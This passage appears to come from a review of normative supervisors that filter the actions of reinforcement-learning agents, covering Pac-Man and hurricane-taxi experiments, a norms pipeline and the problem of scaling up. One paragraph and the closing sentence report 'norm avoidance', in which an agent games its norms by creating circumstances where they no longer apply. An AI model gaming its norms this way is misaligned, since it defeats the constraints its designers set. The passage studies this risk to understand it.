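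For a single simple norm, learning can work as well as filtering. Neufeld and colleagues note that an earlier agent, which had learned to follow the vegan norm, ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games. Agents with the supervisor ate 0.02 or 0.043 per game, depending on the policy. The supervisor's main advantages are that people can read and change its norms and that it records each violation it detects.

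### A taxi in a hurricane

In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) built a supervisor on `deolingo`, the ASP system that keeps violated duties in the model. For each available action, `deolingo` computes which obligations and prohibitions the agent would break, and the supervisor forwards the actions with the fewest violations.

The test agent is a taxi that must take passengers to their destination, but must go somewhere safe if there is a hurricane. If it isn't yet where it ought to be, a contrary-to-duty obligation requires it to head there. Over 100 episodes, the results were:

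| | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Violations per episode: not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Violations per episode: not heading to safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| Violations per episode: not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Violations per episode: not heading to the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

The taxi always heads in the right direction, but it can't arrive instantly, so the other violations remain. It delivers fewer passengers because it sometimes waits at a safe place until the episode runs out of time. The figures don't show how many of those journeys the taxi should have made in a hurricane, so it's unclear whether 55% is a failure.

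The supervisor can also explain its choices. In one example, a passenger asks to go east to a hotel, but the taxi goes west. The three directions considered break the same number of norms, so the supervisor compares the values behind those norms and ranks safety above duty. The explanation lists the norms involved and this ranking. However, the supervisor uses values only to break ties, so it would choose an action that broke one safety norm over an action that broke two duty norms.

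### A pipeline from norms to behaviour

In all these experiments, the designers supplied the norms and their exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes a pipeline built around π-NoCCHIO, a reinforcement learning agent with advisors who represent different stakeholders. The advisors use formal argumentation, not ASP, to decide whether a norm applies in a given situation. A separate algorithm extracts the arguments behind their decisions from data, so that nobody has to write every exception by hand.

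Alcaraz also studies norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms, for example by creating circumstances where a norm no longer applies. This is a risk for any learning agent whose norms have exceptions, because an exception added to make the norms more reasonable may also give the agent a new way to earn rewards.

### Beyond small games

Pac-Man is a good test of whether a filter works as intended because the rules are completely known, there are only five actions, and researchers can replay the game a thousand times and examine every violation. A program that fails this test is unlikely to succeed at driving on a road.

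Success in the game is much weaker evidence that these methods would work in larger settings. The supervisor has exact data on where each ghost is and how far it can move, so a few dozen bans cover nearly every way of eating one. For a self-driving car, the norm "don't injure anyone" would require similar bans for every combination of speed, road surface and pedestrian behaviour, and the car would have to apply them using sensors that can be wrong. Banning every move that could possibly cause an injury would stop the car from driving at all, so the designer would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

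The learned policies in the Pac-Man studies are also simple, since they estimate rewards from a few features, such as the distance to a ghost. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) and *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) use deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks make these estimates. Designers must still specify which actions break a norm, and an agent with a more capable policy may be better at finding exceptions to exploit.
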